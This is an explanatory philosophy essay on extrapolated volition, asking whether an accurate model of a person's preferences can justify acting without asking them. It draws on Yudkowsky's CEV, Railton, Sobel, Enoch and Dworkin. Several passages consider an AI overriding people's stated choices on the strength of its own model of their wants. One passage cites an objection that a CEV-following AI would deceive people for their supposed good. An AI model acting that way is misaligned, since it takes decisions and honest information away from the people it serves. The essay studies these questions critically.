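# Extrapolated volition: can a good enough model of someone's preferences stand in for asking them?

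## What extrapolated volition is and what asking someone achieves

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and understood themselves better. The term comes from ethics and the study of how advanced AI ought to behave, but people work out each other's extrapolated volition every day. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of someone who goes to the refrigerator to get a friend orange juice, finds only lemonade, and brings that instead. That person predicted what the friend would ask for if the friend knew what was in the refrigerator, and acted on the prediction without going back to check.

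People don't mind this when only a drink is at stake. When more is at stake, it is much less clear that someone with an accurate model of another person may act on it without asking, partly because "why didn't you ask me?" can be a complaint about several different things.

### Fred and the two boxes

The vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which discusses what a very powerful AI should aim at. In its central example, Fred faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the person helping him knows the diamond is in B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B.

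Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if the helper simply hands over box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will look back and wish he had chosen otherwise. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named A only because he guessed badly. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. All four descriptions fit Fred, but they don't always apply together. A man who takes home a piece of glass and never learns that it isn't a diamond may be perfectly happy with it, though he would have refused it had he known. Extrapolated volition matches the last description. It is what the person would choose if better informed, not a second, hidden wish, so the man's extrapolated volition is to refuse the glass.

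A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide what to do. Yudkowsky lists six possibilities without ranking them: advise Fred to ask for B; open the boxes and let him look; hand him B; destroy box A with a flamethrower; quietly move the diamond from B into A; or let Fred make his mistake, so that he takes more care with boxes in future.

Advising him and opening the boxes both work by informing his choice. Fred still picks, and his pick shows whether the helper understood him. Suppose that Fred likes box A for its carved lid and hardly cares about the diamond. If the helper opens both boxes, the misunderstanding costs nothing: Fred looks, shrugs and takes A. If the helper hands him B, or burns A, the helper has staked Fred's afternoon on a guess about the diamond. (Advice is a little weaker than a look, since Fred has to trust the adviser.)

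If the helper hands Fred box B or burns box A, the helper's choice replaces his. If the helper instead moves the diamond into box A, Fred gets both the box he asked for and the diamond, so the result fits his decision and his volition. But the helper still settled the outcome, and Fred mistakenly believes that he guessed well. Anyone who still thinks something went wrong can't be objecting that the helper badly predicted what Fred wanted.

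Letting Fred make the mistake doesn't interfere with his choice, but it also involves modelling him. A helper who justifies it as a lesson is predicting that Fred will learn from the empty box, and presumably that the lesson is worth losing the diamond.

John Stuart Mill described a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts across a bridge that the authorities have found to be unsafe. Mill allows an official, or anybody else, to seize him and turn him back, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river." But Mill allows this only when there is no time to warn the man and the harm is certain. If there is only a risk of harm, other people should do no more than warn him, and he must judge for himself whether to take it.

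### Idealised preferences and how to reach them

Fred needed only one fact, but philosophers who define a person's good by what that person would want usually require much more. Idealised preferences are those a person would have under some stated set of better conditions, and the choice of conditions matters a great deal. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), by lukeprog and crazy88 on the forum LessWrong, collects the main versions. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered what a man would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. In 1971, John Rawls had the person reflect carefully on what it would be like to carry out different plans of life. In 1982, John Harsanyi required all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice.

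Peter Railton's 1986 version adds a step. He asked what a fully informed person would want *himself to want* in his actual situation. lukeprog and crazy88 give an example that shows why this matters. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look them up. If a helper acted on the informed person's wishes, the ordinary person wouldn't find out when to go. The helper's model therefore has to predict what the informed version would recommend to the uninformed one.

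Extrapolation is one way of arriving at idealised preferences. According to lukeprog and crazy88, an idealised agent can be described by listing perfections, such as infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated agent is what a particular person would become through certain changes or experiences, and it need not be perfect. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that carries out the changes a "dynamic". It takes in what the modeller knows about the person (perhaps a complete readout of the brain, or an approximate model of the mind) and about the world, and produces an account of what the person would want.

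Arbital lists three directions for extrapolating a single person's volition. The first is more knowledge, as in the lemonade example. The second is considering more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. A campaigner against green shoes believes he acts out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind.

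The procedure is supposed to predict the outcome of something that could, in principle, happen to the person. Yudkowsky describes it as inserting the new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for another fifty years. Nobody proposes actually putting Fred through this, so in practice we would have only an approximation, which may not match the result of the full process.

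Calling a process an extrapolation does not make it one. Yudkowsky points out that the label would fit a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. To guard against this, he says every step must start from the person's existing standards. The modeller can ask what Fred, rather than the modeller, would count as wise if Fred knew more and thought faster, then ask that slightly wiser Fred the same question, and keep track of how far the result has moved from the original Fred.

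### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures for tracking an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they are still useful for describing how an extrapolation can go badly.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated volition is. A person may predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one. The uncertainty may come from real randomness, facts the modeller lacks, or a calculation too large to carry out. The definition counts all three as spread, although more data would help only with the missing facts.

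*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A muddled person might not want a banana tomorrow if they get one, but complain indignantly that they wanted one if they don't. Even a perfect model of this person wouldn't help anyone please them, because an accurate model would include the contradiction. Fred would also be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was then bewildered and angry to find A empty.

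*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The actual decision is at zero distance. The person would readily accept a short-distance result, such as "the diamond is in B", once it was explained. A medium-distance result would seem obvious only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and sincerely believes that he would be protecting others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror. A long-distance result is incomprehensible to the person as they are now.

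The measures vary independently. An extrapolation can be quite certain and still be far from the person's current views. It can also be precise on one question and very uncertain on another. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what his volition would be on how to write the code of a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of schooling, and different possible futures of Fred would write different programs. But Fred today would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips, even if he has never seen a paperclip. It is often much easier to extrapolate what a person would reject than what they would choose. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky would let a friend act on an extrapolation only if its distance is short, and that limit is relevant to how much his own theory can justify.

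He devised all of this for a larger purpose. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is his proposal that a very powerful AI should extrapolate the volitions of all humankind, act where they agree, and leave options open where they do not. The proposal still draws comment: *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a forerunner while declining to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint, and *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, which is the quietly moved diamond on a grander scale. Combining billions of volitions raises problems of its own, about majorities and vetoes, that have little to do with asking. Whether a model can stand in for asking is already a hard question for one person and one model. (According to LessWrong's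 *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, people now often say "CEV" when they mean a single person's idealised wants. The plain term "extrapolated volition" is clearer for that.)

### Three reasons to ask

If the helper has an excellent model of Fred, what is lost by not asking him depends on what asking would have achieved. Asking could achieve at least three things. Yudkowsky's essay touches on more than one of them but does not separate them.

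The most obvious thing asking provides is evidence. A person usually knows things about their own wants that nobody else does, and asking is an easy way to learn them. When a correspondent worried that CEV might override inalienable rights, Yudkowsky replied that the AI "has to ask you" what those rights are, because the perception of them "isn't recorded anywhere else". In that case the AI needs the content of the person's mind, and a good enough reading of it would serve as well as an answer, or perhaps better. When Fred is asked which box he wants, he sincerely says A, but his answer is a poor guide to his volition. A helper would learn more by asking what he hopes to find. So far as the purpose of asking is to find out what someone wants, the choice between asking and using a model should depend on which is more accurate, and sometimes that should be the model.

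Asking can also lead people to form a view they did not have. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the context of a decision shapes preferences, and that opinion polls and their successors seldom capture them objectively. They are writing about collective decisions, but the same thing happens when one person chooses from a menu. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could try to work out what this person would request after learning that their preferences run in a circle, but Arbital concedes that the result might vary wildly with how one explained the circle. If it does, a model can predict the person's request after each explanation, but it cannot by itself pick the explanation. One fallback Arbital suggests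 is to let the person choose their own toppings and make sure that nobody has poisoned the pizza.

Forming a view oneself may also have value. When asked what he would do if he disagreed with humanity's CEV, Yudkowsky, who invented the idea, answered that he would have no obligation to change his mind. He wrote that he had to decide things for himself "so that someday I can grow up and vote." This suggests that he saw deciding as more than a way to report a volition he already had.

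Finally, an answer can authorise an action. IAI's *The limits of consent* gives everyday examples. Taking someone's property is theft unless the owner agrees, and putting needles and permanent ink into someone's skin is a serious assault unless they consent to a tattoo. Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) describes this as a power that people wield by sheer exercise of will, creating and removing barriers to what others may do. The owner's "yes" creates the permission rather than providing evidence that it already existed. Philosophers disagree about whether a mental attitude is enough for consent or the person must also do something outwardly, which Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) lists among the open questions. On either view, the attitude or act must be the person's own, and a forecast that Fred would agree is neither. Some philosophers nonetheless give weight to hypothetical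 consent, which is consent that someone has not given but would.

Small changes to Fred's case show the difference. In the original, the helper knows that Fred wants the diamond, so asking him would only add delay. Suppose instead that box A holds a bundle of his grandmother's letters, and Fred has never had to weigh letters against diamonds. The helper may be able to predict which he would choose, but Fred has not yet decided, and the way he hears about the choice may affect his decision. Or suppose the contents are as in the original, but box A belongs to Fred. A helper who wants to burn it needs his permission, and correctly predicting that he would have given it is not obviously the same as having it.

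Whether an accurate model can stand in for asking therefore depends on what the asking is for. If the aim is to find out what someone wants, the model can stand in to the extent that it is accurate. If the person hasn't decided yet, it matters whether there is a definite decision to predict, and whether the person loses something when others act before they have reached it. If the act needs permission, the model's accuracy may not matter. A friend who says "I knew you'd say yes" and one who replies "you should still have asked" can both be right, because the first is talking about evidence and the second about permission.

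## The case that an accurate enough model is enough

Someone who brings lemonade because there is no orange juice doesn't usually have to defend it. But there is an argument in their defence, and it covers much more than drinks:

1. To help someone is to serve what they would want on reflection.
2. Someone's answer to a question matters only as evidence of what they would want on reflection.
3. A model of a person can be better evidence of this than the person's answer.
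4. Therefore, a helper with a good enough model may act on it instead of asking.

Anyone who thinks that an answer can also create a permission, or that people lose something when others decide for them, will reject premise 2 because of the word "only", and needn't dispute the rest of the argument. If either view is right, better evidence doesn't make asking unnecessary.

The argument also has a gap, because its premises are about what helps a person and its conclusion is about what a helper may do. Yudkowsky separates the two when he imagines that Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve, and asks whether murdering Steve would be "helping Fred". He thinks not, but adds that he wouldn't do it in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. Someone could likewise agree that acting on an accurate model is the most helpful thing to do and still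 think it wrong.

### What it is to help someone

What helps a person depends on what they care about, corrected for what they don't know, as two examples show. In an example from Arbital, someone who doesn't want to be poisoned asks for orange juice, unaware that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. Giving them the juice wouldn't help them. Similarly, putting pepperoni on a vegetarian's pizza is a poor way to help, even if they would like that taste best. These examples support premise 1 over the views that helping means giving people what they ask for or what they would most enjoy.

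Philosophers have developed this thought into theories of a person's good, which Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts. One of the most detailed is in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton first observes that our wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of consideration, as we notice in hindsight. To correct for this, he imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about A's body, psychology, circumstances and history. As in the example of the film times, A+ has to recommend what to want in A's position, not his own. Roughly, A's good is what A would seek if he knew what he was doing.

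Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is homesick but also dehydrated, and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon improve his condition and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find them, but would still want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place.

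A defender of substitution can use this example because Lonnie can't discover his mistake by looking inward. Railton points out that introspection often fails to reveal dehydration. If a helper asks Lonnie whether he is sure he wants milk, he will say he is. Railton compares him with Tad, a traveller in the same state who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless, even though both did what they wanted. It wouldn't help Lonnie to convince himself that milk was good for him.

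On Railton's view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution, his tastes, the likely course of his dehydration and the liquids available. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear fluids, but his approval isn't what makes them good for Lonnie. So a helper who knows the relevant facts doesn't have to simulate an all-knowing Lonnie, and a good pharmacist might be enough. The pharmacist does have to know about Lonnie in particular, since Railton doesn't assume that the same things are good for everyone. He even accepts that some people, because of how they are made, may need rather unappealing things to flourish.

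This is good but incomplete support for premise 1. Railton is defining what is good for a person, and people also want things other than their own good. Rosati notes that not everything someone would want if fully informed is part of their well-being. Suppose a woman would, on full reflection, give most of her savings to her brother. A helper who protects her savings might be serving her good, but isn't doing what she would want. Under premise 1, the helper should follow her reflective wants, including the generous ones, and a theory of well-being doesn't by itself show that helping means doing this.

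Richard Brandt, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1979, puts the person's own desires through "cognitive psychotherapy" instead of consulting a separate adviser. Loeb (1995) summarises this process as the greatest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive the process or result from it (quoted in Murphy 1999). Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles. The professor would already prefer the new job if he weren't appalled by the thought of leaving Harvard, and cognitive psychotherapy might well remove that horror.

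A helper could act differently depending on which of the two theories it follows. If the professor's horror wouldn't survive the treatment, it has no weight under Brandt's test, and he should go. Railton's adviser has to consider the professor as he is now, who would still be appalled when he moved. The adviser might tell him to stay, or to visit Los Angeles for a term first. A helper who wants to act on the professor's informed preference must first know which theory's version to model.

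Michael Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about what people have reason to do, rather than what benefits them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Smith among philosophers who use idealised wants to explain such reasons, and suggests that he may idealise because he thinks a better-informed person is more rational. Smith's theory is closer to premise 1 than a theory of well-being is, because people have reasons that have nothing to do with their own benefit. But it raises a new difficulty, since a man may have an excellent reason to telephone his mother even if nobody would help him by telephoning her on his behalf.

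### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

All of these theories replace what people want with what they would want under better conditions. Enoch (2005) asks in *Why idealize?* what justifies this replacement.

Enoch compares idealizing a person's wants with checking the time. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because there is a correct time and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to clean anything. Similarly, he thinks, if some things are valuable whether or not anyone wants them, it makes sense to ask what a calm and informed person would want, because such a person is more likely to notice which things are valuable. Defenders of ideal-adviser theories can't give this reason, because on their account a person's wants are what make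 things good for that person.

Another reason for idealising that Enoch considers is that it gives more believable results, since a theory based on actual wants would make milk good for Lonnie. He replies that this is ad hoc, because the philosophers began with actual wants, saw that the results were bad, and changed the theory until the results improved. David Lewis offers a different reason, which is that people who are unsure whether something is good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch agrees, but thinks they implicitly assume there is an independent value to detect. He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel fairly remarks that this is a large exception, because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit.

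The challenge affects whether a model of Fred can replace asking him. If his informed wants are a guide to what is valuable independently of them, the helper's task is to find out what is valuable, and a model of Fred is only one way to do that. If nothing is good for Fred until he wants it, the helper needs a reason to prefer the wants of an imaginary Fred to those of the actual Fred, who is asking for box A.

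Sobel thinks there is such a reason. On his view idealisation does track independent facts, but they are facts about what the options are like, not about which one is valuable. His example is a careful test of which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. The testers would cleanse the taster's palate between samples, make sure the taster was equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste didn't always affect the same flavour. These precautions make sure that the taster is responding to the ice cream, and the testers can take them without having any idea which flavour ought to win.

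Desires in general work the same way, according to Sobel. A woman might desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. A desire that depends on a false picture of its object isn't a response to the object as it really is, and Sobel thinks that anyone who ties a person's good to their desires has every reason to discount it.

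Sobel also denies that actual wants have any special claim. Enoch thought that what is good for me must connect with me as I am now. Sobel replies that butter pecan ice cream may suit someone very well before they have tasted it or thought of wanting it. Travellers happily ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the desires that resulted from the advice would seem alien.

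I​t seems fair to say that Sobel succeeds as far as information is concerned. There is nothing arbitrary about preferring a want that is based on a true picture to one that is based on a false picture, and a helper doesn't need a theory of independent value to prefer it. This is enough for Fred's boxes and for Lonnie's milk. (The dispute went on, as the title of Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* makes clear.)

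But the reply justifies much less than extrapolated volition involves. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't be relied on to forecast the options accurately. Yudkowsky's procedure also makes people think faster, gives them more self-control and makes them more like the people they wish they were. Extrapolating a Fred with less hatred for Steve doesn't give Fred a clearer view of what killing Steve would be like, so something else must justify that step, perhaps Fred's own belief that hatred is never a reason to kill. That seems a perfectly good justification, but the helper can appeal to it only if Fred already holds such a value.

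It may be impossible to provide an accurate forecast for every option at once. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had several kisses can no longer find out what another would have been like as a first kiss. This is one of several reasons to doubt that fully informed preferences are definite.

Sobel's cases also leave the decision to the person. The parent in his article says "try it, you might like it", and the traveller hears about a restaurant and then decides whether to go. These cases show that something can be good for a person who doesn't yet want it, but the claim that someone else may choose it for them needs further argument.

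### When people's answers are poor evidence

Premise 3 is the easiest to support with ordinary cases. People sometimes answer badly because they don't know the facts. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness, but if someone asks him today whether it matters to him, he will sincerely say yes.

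Haste has similar effects. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. A more familiar case is a customer who is late for a train and agrees to buy insurance because agreeing is quicker than reading about it.

Pressure can make an answer almost worthless. Suppose a manager asks an employee, in front of the whole team, whether she minds working on Saturday, and she says she doesn't. A colleague who knows that her son plays football on Saturdays has a better idea of what she wants than the manager who asked. Railton mentions that instruments for sampling preferences also tend to affect the preferences people express, and that merely reflecting on one's preferences can do the same.

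So premise 3 is true as stated, since a model *can* be better evidence than an answer. But most of these cases also support asking people in a better way. The manager could speak to the employee in private, the customer could have a day to think, and someone could tell Alfred about the aliens. When there is a better way to ask, the model has to be more accurate than the answer it would produce, which is much harder than being more accurate than a hurried answer.

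It also matters what the helper knows that the person doesn't. Sobel mentions Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants to drink petrol because he believes it is gin. An onlooker who stops him knows more about the bottle and needs to know hardly anything about the man. The same goes for Fred and for Lonnie. In each case the helper takes the person's aim as given (a drink, a diamond, a settled stomach) and corrects a mistake about how to achieve it. Often the helper knows the aim because the person has stated it. These cases are therefore good evidence that an outsider can improve on someone's answer about means, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can improve on an answer about ends. To know whether the professor would get over leaving Harvard, the helper needs a model of the professor, not just knowledge of Los Angeles.

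Arbital makes a more ambitious claim. If a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI ran an approximate extrapolation on a good model of someone's mind, and told them that after thinking for a while they wouldn't want to eat cows, they would have learned something true about whether eating cows is right. This claim depends on Arbital's theory that "right" refers to the result of the extrapolation. Even if the theory is correct, the AI in this example only tells the person what it found, and the person still decides whether to eat cows.

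The step from premise 3 to the conclusion has another difficulty. Even if a model is better evidence than an answer, the two together can be better than either alone. So a model is "good enough" only if the answer would make no difference to what the helper should do. This is true of Fred if the helper already knows what he will say and why he is mistaken. But if Fred's answer mentions the carved lid, the model was wrong about him. Whether it is worth asking in case of such a surprise depends on how likely it is, how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble it is to ask.

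### Yudkowsky's rule for friends

Yudkowsky nevertheless recommends that people largely avoid acting on their models of each other in everyday life. A friend should act only on short-distance extrapolations, and if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the friend should accept his answer as final. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as an exception that society recognises, and calls such exceptions dangerous.

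The lemonade passes this test easily. Lonnie's helper may bring water and explain why, but if Lonnie still wants milk after hearing the explanation, he gets milk under the rule.

Yudkowsky then argues that genies are different from humans, and that "different precautions apply." In his example, somebody gives Fred a genie, and Fred makes a dangerous wish. The genie tries to explain the danger, Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky doesn't think that whoever gave Fred the genie has helped him, and sees little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet".

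So a genie that obeys Fred fails to help him. But a genie can decline to grant a fatal wish without imposing some other outcome that it thinks Fred would prefer, so the example doesn't give a powerful and accurate helper permission to overrule people. Fred's refusal also differs between the two cases, because the friend has to respect a Fred who has heard the argument, while the genie is dealing with a Fred who won't listen to it. Yudkowsky doesn't say what a genie should do about a Fred who listens, understands, and still wants his wish.

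He gives two reasons for the rule. Our ability to extrapolate is too unreliable, and our evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good" is too strong. An accurate model would fix the unreliability. It wouldn't remove the tendency to interfere, but a machine might not have that tendency at all. Both reasons concern defects in the helper, so if they were the only reasons, a helper without those defects could ignore the rule.

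Other parts of the essay suggest that accuracy isn't enough. Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. Even if the politician happened to be right, everyone else would have no way of knowing it, and Fred's protest would be the best evidence they had. Yudkowsky later gives a safety rule against trusting anything until you see that it works better than you do. So a model may have to be shown to be accurate, to people other than its owner, before anyone should let it overrule a person's answer. Better checking could in principle meet that requirement.

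Checking a model's accuracy doesn't solve the problem that its predictions may be too distant for us to understand. Yudkowsky supposes there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't now understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, though probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. He is cautious partly because the prediction has a 20% chance of being wrong, and partly because nobody alive could understand why they were getting so much cheesecake. The second reason would still apply if the prediction were 100% certain. He later writes that he could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason for doing so, because otherwise it is hard to remember why he cares. He isn't firm about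 this, and elsewhere in the essay he demotes his rules about how strongly an extrapolation should influence events, saying they might not belong in the initial design.

Finally, people may not want others to act on predictions about them, however accurate the predictions are. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns to predict humans and then predicts that they wouldn't want a mere machine to predict them. He says the whole attempt should then end harmlessly. More generally, if extrapolation shows that we wouldn't want anyone to act on our extrapolated volitions, the system should replace itself with something else we want or shut down. Similarly, if Fred would, on reflection, want to choose between the boxes himself, then Premise 1 requires a helper with an accurate model of him to ask him. A more accurate model would only show more clearly that he wants to make the choice.

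However, this protects Fred's choice only if the model predicts that he would want to make it. Suppose Fred insists today on choosing for himself, but a wiser Fred wouldn't mind having the choice made for him. Yudkowsky says that a person's immediate decision "does count for something" in their extrapolated volition, but the rest of the extrapolation can outweigh it. Anyone who thinks the choice simply belongs to Fred will find this protection too weak, because it makes his right to choose depend on a prediction about how much he would care.

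## The case that the person must actually decide

Neither of Yudkowsky's reasons for caution would apply to a helper with a perfect model of Fred and no urge to meddle. Some philosophers would still say that such a helper may not burn Fred's own box unless Fred himself agrees.

### Consent as a power

Fred's consent is missing. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Massimo Renzo gives the example of someone who is desperate to catch a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. By agreeing, the friend temporarily gives up the right that the traveller not take the car, and so releases the traveller from the duty not to take it. Taking it may still be wrong overall, perhaps because the trip isn't important and the friend's family badly needs the car.

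Hurd describes a power to create and remove barriers at will, which philosophers call a normative power. In US law, as Pozen and Levinson (2026) point out, consent distinguishes an enforceable contract from a non-binding promise, and a neighbourly visit from a trespass.

A power has its usual effect only when somebody uses it. If a judge would have signed a warrant but the police never asked, the police have no warrant. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares hypothetical consent with hypothetical water, which does nothing for someone who is thirsty now. If Fred complains that somebody used his property, they can answer him with "you said I could" but not with "you would have said I could", because in the second case Fred hasn't used his power to give permission.

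The best-known version of this objection is in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1973 paper *The Original Position*, which criticised John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would agree on if they were temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker sort of contract, so it can't bind people who never agreed to it.

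Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player may say, "You would have agreed to this if I had raised it before we started." Dworkin thinks this is a roundabout way of saying that throwing the hand in is fair. If the second player could show that it isn't fair, the claim about what they would have agreed to would add nothing.

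In another of his examples, a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he finds out what it is worth. A court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because of what he would have accepted on Monday.

A defender of extrapolation can object that this example moves from knowledge to ignorance, when extrapolation should move the other way. Suppose, then, that the owner wrongly thinks his painting is valuable and has turned down $100 for it. A dealer knows that it is a worthless copy and that the owner would gladly accept the offer if he knew this too. While the owner is out, the dealer takes the painting and leaves $100 on the table. This still looks like theft, even though the owner is better off and would have agreed if he had been better informed.

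### Whether hypothetical consent does any work

The poker example contains a further objection, which Enoch makes more precise. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and would agree to it if she were awake. She would agree because she wants to live, is afraid of death, and cares about people and projects that she would lose by dying. These seem to be good enough reasons for the doctor to go ahead, without any mention of consent. Applied to this patient, what Enoch calls the Transitivity Argument goes as follows:

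1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would consent to it.
2. The patient would consent because of her underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that holds because of something else again, then the first holds because of the last.
4. Therefore, the doctor may give the transfusion because of the patient's underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

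If this is right, a model of what people would agree to is at best evidence. Enoch compares using such a model to asking "What would Jesus do?", which can help someone find the right action even if the action isn't right *because* Jesus would do it.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, because denying it would mean that the patient's hypothetical consent has no basis. We also choose the hypothetical conditions (awake, informed, rational) because we expect people in those conditions to respond better to reasons. Enoch doesn't want to reject premise 3 either, although he warns that "because" may mean different things in the first two premises. A patient might consent because of a silly belief, which would explain her consent without justifying anything.

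His main reply is to accept the argument as far as step 4 and deny that step 5 follows. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Suppose that any of several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A biologist may explain the substance's effect better by citing its solubility than its particular structure, because the other structures would have had the same effect. Solubility depends on physics, but it still helps explain the effect. In the same way, the patient might agree to the transfusion out of fear, love of life, duty to her family, blind obedience to doctors, or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all of these cases, and only when she would agree, then it matters *that* she would agree, not why.

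Enoch thinks whether this reply works depends on which hypothetical conditions we choose. It works for "if she were awake", and also for "if he knew that the bridge was unsafe", since we don't care why the man would then turn back. It works less well for "if he were rational", because asking what a rational person would agree to may already be asking what there is good reason to do.

Extrapolated volition is open to this problem because it involves much more than waking someone up. If a modeller predicts what a wiser Fred would want, the modeller's idea of wisdom may entirely determine the answer, and "Fred would want it" may add nothing. Yudkowsky's requirement that every step start from Fred's existing standards helps, because it gives Fred's own outlook some influence on the result. Enoch allows something similar when he says that the problem seems to disappear if being rational only means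 pursuing one's existing aims well.

### Five patients and the salt

So far the reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. Enoch argues that it sometimes does by comparing five patients who need a transfusion to survive. The first is the unconscious patient who would gladly agree. Two others are awake and refuse, one because she is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against transfusions, and the other because he is afraid of needles. The last two are just like them but unconscious, and would also refuse if awake.

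Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the unconscious patient who would agree and the unconscious patient who is afraid of needles. He isn't sure what the doctor should do about the other three, but he is confident that it is worse to give the transfusion to the Christian Scientist than to the man who is afraid of needles, whether both are awake or both are unconscious.

We can't explain this difference by predicting what the patients would say, since both would say no. Imagining them as more rational doesn't help either, because Enoch stipulates that rational versions of them would have lost the fear and the faith. The difference also doesn't depend on how they would feel afterwards. Enoch thinks it would remain even if the Christian Scientist were happy to find that she had received the transfusion, as she might be if her religion only forbids accepting one and doesn't treat having had one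 as bad.

His explanation, which draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is that the two refusals differ in depth. The man who is afraid of needles doesn't want the transfusion, but he may also wish he weren't afraid and that the fear didn't control what he does. The Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and to act on it. It is part of who she takes herself to be, so giving her the transfusion is something like "an assault on the self".

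This is awkward for many theories of idealised preferences. If a more rational version of the Christian Scientist would not be religious, a helper who follows that version's preferences will order the transfusion. To avoid an assault on the Christian Scientist's self, the helper has to model the commitments she actually has, including any that wouldn't survive Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy.

Enoch then imagines that his daughter, who is worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists, explaining that he understands the risk, that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, although salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. A long and healthy life arguably matters more to him than a tasty dinner, but she would still be ignoring that the decision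 is his.

He concludes that people use "autonomy" for two different concerns. *Non-alienation* is whether someone's life goes according to their own values and deep commitments. *Sovereignty* is whether they have the last word on things that are theirs to decide. The two usually go together, but in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) mentions weak-willed people whom somebody else stops from giving in to temptation. The interference may bring their lives closer to their commitments, but it can still violate their sovereignty.

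An accurate model can serve non-alienation, because a person's commitments are facts that other people can discover and respect, but it can't provide sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, what he would have decided under better conditions makes no difference. Enoch therefore thinks that overriding the conscious man's fear of needles infringes only the man's sovereignty, while overriding the conscious Christian Scientist also goes against her deep commitments. When both are unconscious, he thinks sovereignty no longer matters in the same way, but her commitments still do.

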